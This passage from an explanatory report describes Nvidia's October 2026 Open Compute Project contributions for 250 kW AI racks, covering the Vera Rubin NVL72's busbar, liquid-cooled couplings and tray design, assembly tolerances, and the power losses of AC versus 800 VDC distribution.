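# Nvidia's open standards for building AI data centres with 250 kW racks

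## What Nvidia announced in October 2026

Nvidia, the American company whose chips train and run many of the largest AI models, presented a group of open designs and specifications for building, powering and cooling AI data centres on 12 October 2026. It presented them in San Jose, California, at the Global Summit of the Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry body through which companies share designs for data centre equipment. Nvidia contributed designs for its newest server rack, a cabinet of computers that can draw up to 250 kilowatts (kW). It also published a common specification with AMD, Google and Meta for the buildings that house such racks, and another with Google, Meta and Microsoft for how large AI sites should respond when the electricity grid falters.

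The summit is OCP's annual conference. Patrizio (2026), in *OPC Global Summit*, found that the hardware on show had only AI in common. Attendance reportedly reached a record 15,000. According to Martin (2026), in *6 Big Intel, AMD And Nvidia AI Data Center Announcements*, the organiser declared the event full and said it would turn away anyone without a registration, even those who had already booked travel. Ian Buck, Nvidia's vice president of hyperscale and high-performance computing, gave a keynote on the first evening.

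### Designs, specifications and product plans

The rack belongs to Vera Rubin, the hardware generation after Nvidia's Blackwell. That generation's main product, the Vera Rubin NVL72, combines 72 Rubin GPUs (the processors that do most AI calculation) and 36 Vera CPUs (general-purpose processors) in one rack, according to Nvidia's summit page (Nvidia, 2026). Nvidia contributed designs for the rack and for its compute trays, the flat server modules that slide into it. Both follow MGX, Nvidia's modular architecture for servers and racks, which other manufacturers use to build their own systems.

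*Nvidia opens Vera Rubin architecture to help scale AI factories* (Gibson, 2026), which stays close to Nvidia's own text, reports that Nvidia and other companies contributed to the third-generation MGX reference design through a programme that OCP calls the Open DC Initiative. A reference design is a worked-out example that builders may copy or adapt. The accompanying specification, MGX 1.2, fixes dimensions, interfaces and limits so that parts from different makers fit together. Its additions include coolant connectors that join automatically and a liquid-cooled power conductor for 5,000 amperes.

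Nvidia also released a specification for a CPU-only rack. It holds up to 256 Vera CPUs, according to 张 in *英伟达开放Vera Rubin机架设计，AI数据中心标准之争提前打响*. Nvidia aims it at AI agents, programs in which a model works through a task in many steps. CPUs do the work an agent needs between calls to the model. That work includes executing code, processing data and running evaluations, as Nvidia's Joe DeLaere explained to Dotson (2026) in *Nvidia tackles AI factory scaling bottlenecks with open rack designs*.

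The two co-published documents concern the site and its grid connection. The Open Data Center Specification (ODCS), at version 0.7, covers power architecture, cooling and physical layout. The Grid Resilience Specification covers staying connected to the grid through a disturbance and returning to near-full load in less than two seconds. AMD is named on the ODCS even though it sells GPUs and racks that compete with Nvidia's.

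Nvidia released four open source components for DSX OS that configure network switches, test clusters of GPUs before use, manage racks and prepare bare machines for tenants. DSX OS is the software layer of DSX, Nvidia's set of reference designs, qualification rules and software for "AI factories", its term for data centres built mainly to train and run AI models.

The remaining items are product announcements. Meta is adopting an Nvidia switch chip, Nvidia and Cisco have defined a new format for optical modules, and future Nvidia network cards will support a Google protocol. Visionbay, an AI infrastructure company, introduced plans for a site design that distributes power at 800 volts direct current (800 VDC). The table draws mainly on the list in *Nvidia backs open standards for AI factory builds* (Mitchell, 2026).

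| Item | Who stands behind it | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MGX 1.2, with Vera Rubin rack and compute tray designs | Nvidia, with other contributors to the MGX reference design | Specification and designs, contributed to OCP |
| Vera CPU rack | Nvidia | Rack design specification; the rack itself dates from March 2026 |
| Open Data Center Specification v0.7 | AMD, Google, Meta, Nvidia | Published draft, numbered below 1.0 |
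| Grid Resilience Specification | Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia | Published specification |
| DSX OS components | Nvidia | Open source software; one component, Config Manager, is a developer preview |
| Spectrum-6 in Meta's N-IceCube switch | Meta, Nvidia | Product that Meta is adopting |
| USFP optical module format | Nvidia, Cisco, with TE Connectivity and Amphenol on parts | Announced standard; work on connectors, cages and modules continues |
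| Falcon Transport on Nvidia network cards | Google, Nvidia | Planned for future ConnectX-10 and BlueField products |
| K-1 site design | Visionbay, with power and thermal systems from Vertiv and Nvidia's 800 VDC reference architecture | Product plan |

Accounts of the event differ on which design uses 800-volt distribution. 张 attributes it to the newly opened rack design, while Mitchell and Gibson attribute it to Visionbay's K-1. Mitchell and Gibson's account fits the figures better. A 5,000-ampere conductor delivers 250 kW at 50 volts, which is within the 48 to 54 volts that racks have long used. At 800 volts, the same power would require only a little over 300 amperes, so there would be no need for a liquid-cooled 5,000-ampere bar. Builders ordering MGX 1.2 racks should therefore not assume that they take 800 volts directly.

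The trade reports mostly repeat Nvidia's claims, so the benefits they list, such as shorter assembly, test and service times, are Nvidia's own estimates. *NVIDIA 在 OCP 开放 Vera Rubin 机架设计* (2026), in the Chinese trade journal 电子产品世界, is more reserved. It notes that Nvidia gave no prices or formal availability date for Vera Rubin systems, that no independent performance data exist, and that contributing a design does not mean customers are running it in volume.

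### Why racks draw more power, and what a common blueprint is for

A data centre is a building full of racks. Each rack is about as tall as a wardrobe and holds servers, network switches and power equipment. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Dives Into Technical Details of Its Blackwell GB200 & GB300 NVL* describes the layout of the Blackwell rack, the predecessor of the Vera Rubin rack. Switches sit at the top. Beneath them, a power supply converts high-voltage alternating current from the building into direct current. A busbar, a solid metal conductor down the back of the rack, carries that current to the trays.

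Engineers first developed graphics processing units (GPUs) to draw images, which requires many small calculations at the same time. Neural networks need the same kind of arithmetic, both in training, when a model learns from data, and in inference, when the trained model answers requests. A central processing unit (CPU) handles varied work step by step and keeps the GPUs supplied with data.

For most of the industry's history, a typical rack drew less than 10 kW. GPU racks draw more, partly because each chip uses more power than its predecessors. An H100, Nvidia's leading data centre GPU in 2023, draws up to 700 watts, and a server with eight of them takes about 10 kW, as much as a whole conventional rack. Designers also put the chips closer together, because GPUs that work on one model exchange data constantly, and the fastest affordable links between them are copper cables that reach only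 a metre or two. Packing 72 GPUs into one rack lets them work almost as a single processor. The Blackwell rack that does this draws about 120 kW, and the MGX 1.2 design allows roughly twice that. At its limit, one MGX 1.2 rack uses as much electricity as about 200 average American homes, and practically all of it turns into heat that the building must remove.

When racks drew some tens of kilowatts, as 电子产品世界 explains, engineers handled power and cooling mainly in the room, and dealt with computing and networking inside the rack. At 250 kW, the busbar, the coolant connectors and the links between racks become mechanical and electrical interfaces that the rack's designers have to specify, and the room then has to match them. A building with the wrong pipe diameter or too little electrical capacity either cannot take the rack or needs an expensive refit first.

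Refits are hard partly because a data centre takes years to plan and build and then stands for decades, while Nvidia releases new hardware about once a year. Customers' requirements also differ. A hyperscaler, a company such as Google, Meta or Microsoft that runs very large data centres for its own services or cloud, may have its own rack dimensions, voltages and coolant temperatures. A colocation provider, which builds data centres and rents out space, power and cooling, often has to commit to a design before it knows who the tenant will be or which generation of hardware they will bring. If each customer and each generation needs its own drawings, the provider and the makers of its pumps, pipes and switchgear have to start from scratch every time.

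Common blueprints are meant to reduce that repetition. DIGITIMES's *AI巨擘聯手制定資料中心建物OCP標準 引領電源與散熱鏈卡位2027年新商機* (2026) presents the ODCS as an answer to rising power per rack and the difficulty of converting existing sites. According to Mitchell, Nvidia argues that equipment manufacturers, colocation providers and operators could build without relying on one customer's proprietary designs. DeLaere told Dotson that the commercial reason is that the bottleneck is "how fast the world can manufacture and deploy AI factories".

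The argument is plausible for drawings and parts. A pump maker with one interface to serve can make larger batches, and a builder can order before signing a tenant. But a shared interface still leaves a lot of testing, and 电子产品世界 expects some of it to shift from the vendor to the buyer. A vendor that supplied everything also checked that the pieces worked together, whereas a buyer who combines a busbar from one company with coolant connectors from another has to do that checking. The quality of each supplier's documents and test equipment will then affect how long a site takes to open.

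### How the Open Compute Project works

Facebook, now Meta, founded the Open Compute Project (OCP) in 2011 to share the designs of a data centre it had built in Oregon. The idea was that large server buyers gain much more from having many factories make the same cabinets and power supplies than from keeping the designs secret. By 2024 OCP had more than 50 voting members and over 300 community members and startups, including the major hyperscalers and chipmakers, according to GIXtools' *Nvidia contributes Blackwell rack design to Open Compute Project* (2024).

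张 cites the research firm IDC, which counted $154 billion of spending in 2025 on equipment that meets OCP's specifications and expects $892 billion in 2030. IDC now forecasts about $800 billion for 2029, up from the $295 billion it forecast a year earlier. The increase probably owes more to the boom in AI construction than to anything OCP did between the two forecasts, but it explains why suppliers care whose design the specifications describe.

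A contribution usually starts with one or more companies that already have a working design. They write it up as a specification, often with drawings and 3D models, and agree to licence terms that let others use it. Then they bring it to one of OCP's project groups, which cover fields such as racks and power, cooling, networking and data centre facilities. The group discusses the document in meetings open to the community, where engineers from other companies, including competitors, ask for changes. Reviewers also judge it against OCP's tenets, which include openness, efficiency, scalability and sustainability. A committee of representatives from the projects votes on whether to accept it, and the OCP Foundation, the non-profit that runs OCP, publishes the result for anyone to download. Manufacturers can then apply for OCP recognition of products that follow an accepted specification.

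A company may announce a contribution before the review has finished, so the final files may not be available when the press release comes out. A builder has to check OCP's catalogue for the version that the community accepted.

Formal standards, by contrast, take years to write and approve. In the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes international standards for electrical equipment, a national committee represents each member country. The committees nominate experts, who draft a text, and then comment on it over several rounds. The final draft passes only if at least two thirds of the participating members vote in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. Governments and courts treat the resulting standards as authoritative. Regulators refer to them in law, and inspectors and insurers rely on them.

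An OCP specification does not have that standing. No country votes on it, and no law obliges anyone to follow it. It binds a supplier only when a buyer writes it into a contract, and a site that follows it fully must still satisfy the local electrical code. OCP also does not choose between rival designs. Martin reports that at the same summit, server makers showed racks full of Intel CPUs, with many of the racks following OCP's Open Rack v3 standard, and AMD presented Helion, a rack reference design that it calls an "open blueprint" and that also starts from an OCP specification. Nvidia's contribution makes MGX another design that a buyer can specify. OCP has less authority but works faster, which matters because new hardware comes out every year and a standard that took five years would arrive several generations late.

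### From the Blackwell rack to Vera Rubin

In October 2026, Nvidia contributed a complete rack generation for the second time. At the 2024 summit it had contributed designs from the GB200 NVL72, a liquid-cooled rack that connects 36 Grace CPUs and 72 Blackwell GPUs. According to GIXtools, these covered the rack architecture, the mechanical designs of the compute and switch trays, specifications for liquid cooling and the thermal environment, and the volume of the cable cartridge for NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs. In a post on its developer site about the 2024 contribution, Nvidia said that partners were already building on the designs and that this cut the cost and time of new AI data centres.

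Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia contributes Blackwell platform design to the Open Compute Project* reported that OCP's members could then develop their own systems around Blackwell GPUs. According to Wccftech, Nvidia published 3D models, drawings and very long specifications, which anyone can download from OCP. The package described the metalwork, cooling and space for cables, but did not include the chips, which manufacturers still had to buy from Nvidia.

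A year later, at the October 2025 summit, Nvidia showed its next rack. It wrote on its company blog that it planned to contribute the upgraded rack and the compute tray to OCP too, and that more than 50 MGX partners were preparing for the new servers. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia unveils its vision for gigawatt ‘AI factories’* (2025) and StorageReview's *NVIDIA Offers a Preview of What’s Next for Gigawatt-Scale AI Factories* both call the rack the Vera Rubin NVL144. Nvidia later changed the name to NVL72 and added an editor's note to its blog post that describes this as a change of branding. Each Rubin GPU consists of two large pieces of silicon in one package. The 144 in the old name is the number of pieces and the 72 is the number of packages, so both names refer to the same 72-GPU rack.

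Vera Rubin went into production before Nvidia contributed its designs to OCP. On 16 March 2026 Nvidia (2026) announced that seven new chips were in full production and presented five kinds of rack: the NVL72, the Vera CPU rack, and racks for fast inference, for storage and for Ethernet switches. All five are built on the third-generation MGX rack, which Nvidia described in a technical post as the foundation of the system. The contribution therefore changed little for the manufacturers in Nvidia's programme, which had been working from these designs well before October. It matters more to companies outside the programme, and to makers of busbars, connectors and cooling equipment that want to sell to all of the manufacturers at once.

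The rack and compute tray designs that came with MGX 1.2 fulfil a promise Nvidia made about a year earlier, in 2025. The 2024 package also included the mechanical design of the switch tray, which holds the NVLink switches, whereas Nvidia's 2025 promise and 2026 announcement refer to the rack and the compute tray. Nvidia had already presented the Vera CPU rack as a product in March, so only its open specification was new in October. The rack has since become the basis of a wider line, which includes a rack-scale platform of Vera CPUs that Nvidia has announced for scientific computing.

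The two co-published specifications go beyond the 2025 promise. In 2024 Nvidia gave manufacturers a rack design, and buyers had to work out the building themselves. The ODCS and the Grid Resilience Specification cover the pipes, the electrical rooms and the connection to the utility. Nvidia has no authority of its own on those subjects, because it neither builds most of the sites nor runs the grid, so it needed the hyperscalers. Google and Meta co-published both specifications, and Microsoft co-published the one on the grid.

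## The 250 kW rack and its parts

Builders start with the rack, because the electrical rooms, pipes and floor all have to suit its power draw, connections and weight. The Vera Rubin NVL72 is the best-documented rack of the third MGX generation, and it keeps much of the layout of the GB200 NVL72. *Case Study* (Norton, 2025), a talk by one of Nvidia's mechanical engineers, describes the older frame as 600 mm wide, 2,236 mm high and 1,068 mm deep, plus a 132 mm extension at the back that protects cables and pipe fittings. Ten compute trays sit above nine switch trays, with eight more compute trays below. In the new rack, each compute tray holds four GPUs and two CPUs.

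### How much power the rack draws

The 250 kW in the announcement is the maximum for racks that follow MGX 1.2, and a Vera Rubin NVL72 needs less. Nvidia's guide to DSX MaxLPS, a system for fitting more GPUs into a fixed power supply, gives the rack a thermal design power of 227 kW. Engineers use that number to size cables and cooling, but Nvidia notes that it does not predict what a particular job will draw. It applies at MaxP, the GPUs' highest power setting. *Why Vera Rubin Changes Everything About Cooling*, a personal essay by Manish AI based on other people's figures, gives 187 kW for MaxQ, the setting with the best performance per watt.

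Both settings run on the same hardware. *Vera Rubin*, an analysis by Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026) for the research firm SemiAnalysis, explains that software caps each GPU at 2,300 watts in MaxP and 1,800 watts in MaxQ, and that operators can choose any other cap up to 2,300. At the higher cap, 72 GPUs use about 166 kW, nearly three quarters of the rack's total. The lower cap saves 36 kW, most of the 40 kW difference between the two rack figures. MaxP raises the rack's power by about a fifth but its performance by much less, so operators short of electricity have a good reason to run below MaxP.

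In use, a rack may draw far less than either figure. Nvidia ran the language model DeepSeek-R1 on Vera Rubin racks and reported that it could cut the power reserved for each rack from 136 to 101 kW without losing throughput. It did this by tuning GPU settings and using software that reassigns one rack's unused power allowance to its neighbours. Nvidia's own tests covered only inference, and training usually keeps more of the GPUs busy at once. Nvidia tells builders to size the wiring and cooling at the rack for MaxP, whatever they expect to run on the first day. A builder who plans around 101 kW will be unable to run the rack at full power. Assuming that each rack draws 250 kW, however, will oversize the hall by about a tenth.

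### Power shelves and busbar

Electricity enters the rack through power shelves, which are drawers of power supplies that output about 50 volts. According to Chu and colleagues, Nvidia's reference design has four shelves; each is three rack units high (a rack unit, or U, is 44.45 mm) and holds six supplies that together can deliver 110 kW. They call the arrangement N+1, meaning the rack keeps running if one shelf fails. The remaining three can deliver 330 kW, well above what the rack needs. Two would deliver 220 kW, just short of the MaxP figure but enough for MaxQ.

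The power shelves feed the busbar, which carries up to 5,000 amperes. At 50 volts, that is the 250 kW in the specification. An NVL72 drawing 227 kW needs about 4,540 amperes.

Some of that power turns into heat in the metal. The heat equals the current squared times the resistance, so it climbs much faster than the current. If the bar has a resistance of 10 microohms (an assumed value, since the real one depends on its shape and joints), then at full current:

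5,000² × 0.00001 = 250 watts

The same bar would give off 84 watts at 2,900 amperes, the rating Chu and colleagues give for the previous generation. The current has since risen by a factor of 1.7, which triples the heat in the bar.

The bar's 250 watts is a tiny part of the rack's 250 kW of heat, but no moving air carries it away. A solid copper bar two metres long, 100 mm wide and 34 mm thick has a resistance of roughly ten microohms, weighs about 60 kg and has around half a square metre of surface. Still air removes perhaps 5 to 10 watts per square metre for each degree of temperature difference, so the bar would settle some 50 to 90 °C above the surrounding air, which is already warm in a rack whose coolant may enter at 45 °C. Copper also conducts less well as it heats up, by about 0.4% per degree, which adds more heat. Older racks had fans in the trays that kept air moving, but the Vera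 Rubin trays have none. Chu and colleagues attribute the bar's need for liquid cooling to the missing fans and the very high current. A third of a litre of water per minute can carry away 250 watts while warming by about 10 °C.

This estimate overstates the heat in a bar of that size, because the current shrinks along the bar as each tray takes its share. But few designers would use 60 kg of copper for one conductor, and a slimmer bar has more resistance and less surface to shed heat. Liquid cooling makes the slimmer bar possible but also makes it harder to manufacture. Manish AI points out that the coolant must stay electrically isolated from the live metal and keep flowing properly when only some of the trays are in place, and expects few qualified suppliers at first.

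Buyers should ask whether a busbar's current rating is the limit at any one point or the total for the whole bar. For the GB200 rack, Nvidia and Norton both give 1,400 amperes, about half the 2,900 that Chu and colleagues report. A 120 kW rack at 50 volts needs 2,400 amperes, so a bar that could carry only 1,400 in total would be too small. The likely explanation is that the GB200 rack has power shelves at both the top and the bottom, so each end supplies about half the current and no point on the bar carries much more than 1,200 amperes. If so, 1,400 is the limit at any one point and 2,900 is the approximate total from both ends. The 5,000-ampere figure could cause the same confusion if a supplier quotes it without saying where the shelves are.

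The trays of the Vera Rubin NVL72 accept only about 50 volts, so a site that distributes power at 800 VDC still needs this busbar.

### Coolant manifolds and blind-mate couplings

Two vertical pipes, called manifolds, stand beside the busbar. One brings cool liquid to the trays and the other takes warm liquid away. Each tray connects to them through a pair of quick disconnects, which are couplings with a spring-loaded valve in each half. Pushing the halves together opens the valves, and pulling them apart closes both before liquid can escape. A technician connects a hand-mate coupling by sight and touch. A blind-mate coupling is at the back of the tray, where nobody can see or reach it, and connects when the tray is pushed all the way in. The same push connects the tray to the busbar and the data connectors.

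*UQD* and *UQDB* are OCP's hand-mate and blind-mate couplings. *MQD* and *MQDB* are a smaller pair that Nvidia specified for tight spaces, mostly inside the trays. The Danish manufacturer Danfoss makes the smaller pair with openings of 3.3, 4.9 and 6.4 mm and says they are fully interchangeable with other vendors' versions. Stäubli makes a competing *MQD*, developed with Nvidia's specifications.

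Danfoss lists larger coolant couplings for the Vera Rubin NVL72 than for the earlier GB300 rack, a late version of the Blackwell design. The GB300 rack uses size 04 couplings from the UQD family and a one-inch coupling for its main coolant line, while the Vera Rubin rack uses size 08 and a two-inch coupling. UQD sizes are in sixteenths of an inch, so the opening widens from 6.4 to 12.7 mm and has four times the area.

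The GB200 designs of 2024 already had a blind-mate manifold, which trays join by themselves, although the later MGX 1.2 lists "rack-scale blind-mate liquid cooling" among its additions. Nvidia had also mounted the tray's couplings so that they could float, or shift slightly, to line up with the manifold's. The bigger change is inside the tray, where workers used to attach hoses to the parts one at a time. Danfoss's GB300 list has only the hand-mate MQD, whereas its Vera Rubin list adds the blind-mate MQDB in two sizes. Manish AI counts about 450 quick disconnects in a GB300 rack, each a place where liquid can leak or a worker can make a mistake.

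### Copper links between the trays

The back of the rack also holds the NVLink spine, which joins every GPU to every switch chip. In the GB200 rack, the spine consists of four upright cartridges with more than 5,000 copper cables. Vera Rubin doubles the data rate per GPU without adding cables. Chu and colleagues explain that each pair of wires now carries signals in both directions at once. Each end subtracts a copy of its own outgoing signal from what it receives, leaving the other end's signal.

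The alternative was about 10,000 cables, and the 5,000 in Blackwell had already caused reliability problems at scale. But with the new method, a slight error in the timing of the subtraction can bring down the link, and the signals tolerate less loss. Loss depends partly on how well the connectors meet, so a data connector that stops a fraction of a millimetre short might have worked in a Blackwell rack but may not work in this one.

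The nine switch trays contain half of the data path. Each tray now has four switch chips, twice as many as before, under a single cold plate (a metal block with coolant channels). Manish AI reports that staff can remove a switch tray while the rest of the rack keeps running at reduced bandwidth. This is practical only because power, data and coolant all disconnect in one movement.

### Inside a fanless compute tray

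The back half of a compute tray holds two large circuit boards, each with two GPUs and one CPU. The front half holds the network cards, storage, power conversion and management electronics. The midplane, an upright circuit board with connectors on both faces, sits between the two halves, along with a small manifold that distributes the coolant.

In Blackwell trays, cables connected the network cards near the back to the sockets at the front, because a network signal of 200 gigabits per second fades too quickly on a circuit board to cover that distance. According to Chu and colleagues, these cables were the main point of failure in assembly, since workers had to thread them through a crowded box and could scratch them or damage the ends. Nvidia's designers therefore moved the network cards to the front, beside the sockets. The link that now crosses the tray runs at 64 gigabits per second per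 lane, which is slow enough to travel about half a metre on a circuit board made with better, more expensive materials.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in January 2026 that the change cuts tray assembly from two hours to five minutes. By July Nvidia was claiming one minute. Both times are for assembling a tray in a factory, not for installing it on site.

The tray no longer needs fans because liquid cools everything in it. In the GB200 and GB300, liquid removed about 85% of the heat and air removed the rest. The front modules now have their own cold plates, fitted during manufacture, so final assembly consists mostly of pushing modules into their slots.

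The designers also moved one stage of power conversion. Each main board draws about 4,800 watts and now receives that power at 50 volts, whereas the Blackwell board received it at 12. As in the busbar, the power lost rises with the square of the current. The board needs 96 amperes at 50 volts but would need 400 at 12, which would lose about 17 times as much power in the same metal.

### Configurable bays and 19-inch equipment

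Gibson reported that Nvidia lists configurable input/output bays as a way MGX 1.2 "expands modularity". Buyers can choose what goes into certain bays, but not the shape of the bays. Chu and colleagues found that the front half of the GB300 tray differed a great deal between hyperscalers. In the Vera Rubin tray, buyers can replace the power delivery module, the management modules and BlueField-4, Nvidia's processor for network and storage tasks. Any replacement must match the original's dimensions and connector because, without cables, a module that is a few millimetres too long doesn't meet its connector. Several hyperscalers have therefore had to redo the layout of their own boards.

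The 19-inch support is for everything else in the rack. Most of the world's servers and switches fit a frame 19 inches wide with slots 44.45 mm high, while OCP's Open Rack uses 21-inch trays in 48 mm slots. With the smaller slot, Norton's frame has 48 positions instead of 44, and ordinary switches and management equipment fit without adapters. The tighter spacing also shortens the copper links. Norton estimates a saving of about 120 mm over the 27 slots that hold the trays, though the nominal slot heights give a little under 100 mm. If the Vera Rubin frame also has 48 slots, the trays and four power shelves take up 39, leaving nine for other equipment.

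The table compares the two generations. The entries for coolant couplings come from the GB300, which shares the GB200's frame.

| | GB200 NVL72 | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Rack power | About 120 kW | 227 kW at MaxP, 187 kW at MaxQ |
| Busbar | 1,400 A (Nvidia) or 2,900 A (Chu and colleagues), cooled by air | 5,000 A, cooled by liquid |
| Tray to rack | Blind-mate power, coolant and data | The same, with larger coolant couplings |
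| Inside the compute tray | Cables and hoses fitted by hand | Midplane board and push-fit modules |
| Tray cooling | About 85% liquid, 15% air | All liquid, no fans |
| Coolant opening at the tray | 6.4 mm | 12.7 mm |
| Main coolant coupling | 1 inch | 2 inch |

### The Vera CPU rack

The Vera CPU rack fills the same frame with CPU-only trays. It holds up to 256 CPUs, seven times as many as an NVL72. Each CPU has 88 cores and up to 1.5 terabytes of memory, according to Aubrey, Nvidia's director of technical marketing, so a full rack could have 22,528 cores and 384 terabytes of memory.

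电子产品世界 notes that one frame can take both kinds of tray because the two racks follow the same design for power, cooling and networking. The operator can then stock one set of spare busbars, manifolds and couplings, and technicians learn one way to install and remove a tray. Manufacturers save as well. Wccftech reported that, at the talk where Norton presented his slides, Nvidia described investing once in shared infrastructure and then changing one building block at a time.

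For a builder, the most useful benefit may be a flexible floor plan. Nobody knows how many CPUs AI agents will need per GPU in three years. If every position in a row has the same footprint and connections, the operator can change the mix of CPU and GPU racks later without new pipework, but only if every position has enough power and coolant for a GPU rack. The extra power and cooling capacity is wasted on positions that never receive one. A buyer who wants only CPU racks may also pay for a heavier frame than those racks need.

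### How assembly goes wrong

Blind-mate couplings tolerate only limited misalignment, and the limit varies widely between designs. CEJN's *UQDB couplings* tolerate 1 mm to either side. Danfoss makes a different blind-mate coupling for Open Rack that tolerates up to 5 mm and 2.7 degrees.

Small errors in several parts can easily use up a millimetre of tolerance. Suppose that the alignment between the coupling on the manifold and its partner on the tray depends on six dimensions, including the position of the rail, the width of the tray and the hole in its back plate, and that each may be off by 0.3 mm. If all six err in the same direction, the couplings miss each other by 1.8 mm. Engineers normally assume that such errors are random and mostly cancel, so they take the square root of the sum of the squares. This gives 0.73 mm, and the coupling fits. The assumption fails when a worn tool at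 one factory makes every part off by the same amount. Three dimensions that are always 0.3 mm too large use up 0.9 mm before any random error, although each part is within the tolerance on its drawing. Floating mounts help, but their range is also limited.

The connectors in a GB200 rack also push back with a total force of about 6,000 pounds (2.7 tonnes), so Nvidia added over 100 pounds of steel to stiffen the frame. Spread evenly over 27 trays, that is around 100 kg per tray, more than most people can apply by hand with any control, so the latches have to pull the tray in. If a coolant coupling reaches the end of its travel first, the data pins beside it may not go in all the way, and the tray can appear seated when it is not.

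The floor matters more than it did for lighter racks. A GB200 NVL72 weighs about 1.36 tonnes and stands on 0.72 square metres, a load of 1.9 tonnes per square metre. Many existing raised floors can carry about 1.2 tonnes per square metre. Structural engineers can sometimes count the empty aisle as part of the supporting area, but the weight still rests on four small feet, and the rack has to roll across every panel between the loading dock and its position. The rack is also 2.24 metres tall, which is taller than many standard doors. If the floor is strong enough but not level, it can twist the frame, which moves the rails and uses up part of the millimetre that the couplings need.

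Electrical contacts can fail in a similarly hidden way. One power shelf at full output delivers 2,200 amperes. If dirt or a weak spring adds 10 microohms of resistance where the shelf meets the busbar, the contact gives off 48 watts of heat over a few square centimetres. An ordinary continuity test will not detect the added resistance. Technicians have to measure the voltage drop under load or look for hot spots with a thermal camera.

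Compliance with a specification also depends on its version. Danfoss (2026) limits its claim of interchangeability to vendors that meet version 3.2 of Nvidia's specification for MQD and MQDB. Danfoss's Vera Rubin parts follow the second version of OCP's UQD specification, which changed the coupling's design. The label "MGX" on a data sheet may also refer to an earlier design. Vertiv's MGX rack, for example, comes with a busbar of up to 1,400 amperes, the figure from the GB200 designs. An order should state MGX 1.2, the required current and the version of each coupling.

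Danfoss tests every MQD part for leaks with helium. This shows that the coupling is tight when it leaves the factory, but not that it will stay tight beside another company's coupling, under sideways load, after a year of vibration and exposure to coolant additives. 电子产品世界 expects responsibility for checks of that kind to move from the vendor to whoever adopts the open design. For a rack, the checks include inserting and removing trays many times with parts from each combination of suppliers, holding the coolant circuit under pressure, and running the busbar at full current until its temperature is steady.

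How much of this a buyer has to handle depends on how they buy the rack. According to Chu and colleagues, only Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron have automated assembly for Vera Rubin compute trays, and smaller manufacturers either buy trays from these three or build their own by hand. A buyer who orders a complete rack from one manufacturer can require it to do the testing before delivery. If the buyer orders the frame, busbar and trays separately, the parts may cost less, but the buyer has to set up a trial rack first and agree in the contracts who pays if two compliant parts leak when joined.

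## Bringing power to the rack

A large AI site receives electricity from the utility at medium voltage, typically 13,800 or 34,500 volts of alternating current (AC). The trays in a Vera Rubin rack take direct current (DC) at about 50 volts, and the processors on them run at less than one volt. Equipment along the way lowers the voltage and turns AC into DC, and each conversion loses some power as heat. The builder has to decide where in the building those conversions happen.

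### From the medium-voltage supply to the chip

In the usual design, power reaches the rack as AC. A transformer near the building lowers it to 480 volts, or to 400 or 415 volts in much of the world. The power then passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which turns AC into DC to charge its batteries and back into AC for the hall. Switchgear and cables carry it to the row, and power shelves in the rack convert it to DC at about 50 volts. Converters on the main boards lower that to about 12 volts, and regulators beside each chip lower it to a little under one volt. At that voltage, a 2,300-watt GPU draws nearly 3,000 amperes.

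The table shows the losses as 100 kW travels along this path. They are illustrative values, typical of modern equipment, and vary with the model and load.

| Step in the AC design | Loss | Left of 100 kW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, medium voltage to 480 V | 1% | 99.0 |
| UPS, AC to DC and back to AC | 4% | 95.0 |
| Switchgear and cables | 1% | 94.1 |
| Power shelf, 480 V AC to 50 V DC | 3% | 91.3 |
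| Board converter, 50 V to 12 V | 2% | 89.4 |
| Regulators at the chip, 12 V to under 1 V | 10% | 80.5 |

In an 800 VDC design, Nvidia replaces the chain of AC conversions with a single conversion from AC to 800 volts DC, and the rack uses that voltage directly. Kyber, a later Nvidia rack, has a converter beside the GPU that divides the voltage by 64, from 800 to about 12 volts. According to Nvidia's *Building the 800 VDC Ecosystem for Efficient, Scalable AI Factories*, it takes 26% less board area than a conversion in several stages. The same kind of estimate gives:

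| Step in a native 800 VDC design | Loss | Left of 100 kW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer and rectifier, medium voltage to 800 V DC | 3% | 97.0 |
| DC switchgear and busway | 0.5% | 96.5 |
| Converter, 800 V to 12 V | 2.5% | 94.1 |
| Regulators at the chip, 12 V to under 1 V | 10% | 84.7 |

The efficiency gain is about four percentage points, so the same chips would need about 5% less power from the grid. Most of the gain comes from dropping the UPS's double conversion, since batteries can connect to the DC side. An AC site can get much of this saving by running its UPS in a mode that passes power through unconverted while the grid supply is normal.

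Enverus, an energy research firm, estimates a much larger gain. In its model, according to Nexithon Technologies' *79.8% to 93.8%* (2026), 79.8% of grid power reaches the processors in a conventional site and 93.8% in an 800 VDC site. The lower figure agrees with the first table. The higher one leaves 6.2% for all losses, less than the regulators at the chip usually lose alone, but it is close to the 94.1% that the second table shows just before the regulators. The model may therefore include regulator losses for the conventional site and omit them for the 800 VDC site. Until Enverus's assumptions are clear, a saving of a few per cent is a safer budgeting assumption than one of fourteen points.

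### What a higher voltage does to current and copper

The current in a conductor equals the power divided by the voltage.

| Rack power | Current at 50 V | Current at 800 V |
|---|---|---|
| 250 kW | 5,000 A | 312.5 A |
| 1 MW | 20,000 A | 1,250 A |

Raising the voltage from 50 to 800 volts divides the current by 16. Because heat depends on the square of the current, the same conductor loses 1/256 as much power. The 10-microohm busbar that gives off 250 watts in a 250 kW rack would give off about one watt at 800 volts. In a 1 MW rack, it would give off 4,000 watts at 50 volts and about 16 watts at 800 volts.

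The factor of 256 applies only to the short conductors inside the rack that now run at 50 volts. The rest of the building already uses 415 or 480 volts, so it gains much less. To deliver 250 kW, a three-phase 480-volt supply carries about 300 amperes in each of three wires, while an 800 VDC supply carries 312.5 amperes in each of two. At the same current per square millimetre, the DC supply needs about 31% less copper than the 480-volt supply and about 40% less than a 415-volt one.

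Nvidia puts the copper saving at 45% compared with 415-volt AC, and says the same conductor can carry 85% more power. The two claims are equivalent, because carrying 1.85 times the power per kilogram of copper means using 46% less copper for the same power. Both figures are a little higher than the simple calculation gives, perhaps because Nvidia counts part of the neutral wire that many AC systems have. American sites mostly use 480 volts, so they should expect a smaller saving.

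### How far 50 volts can go

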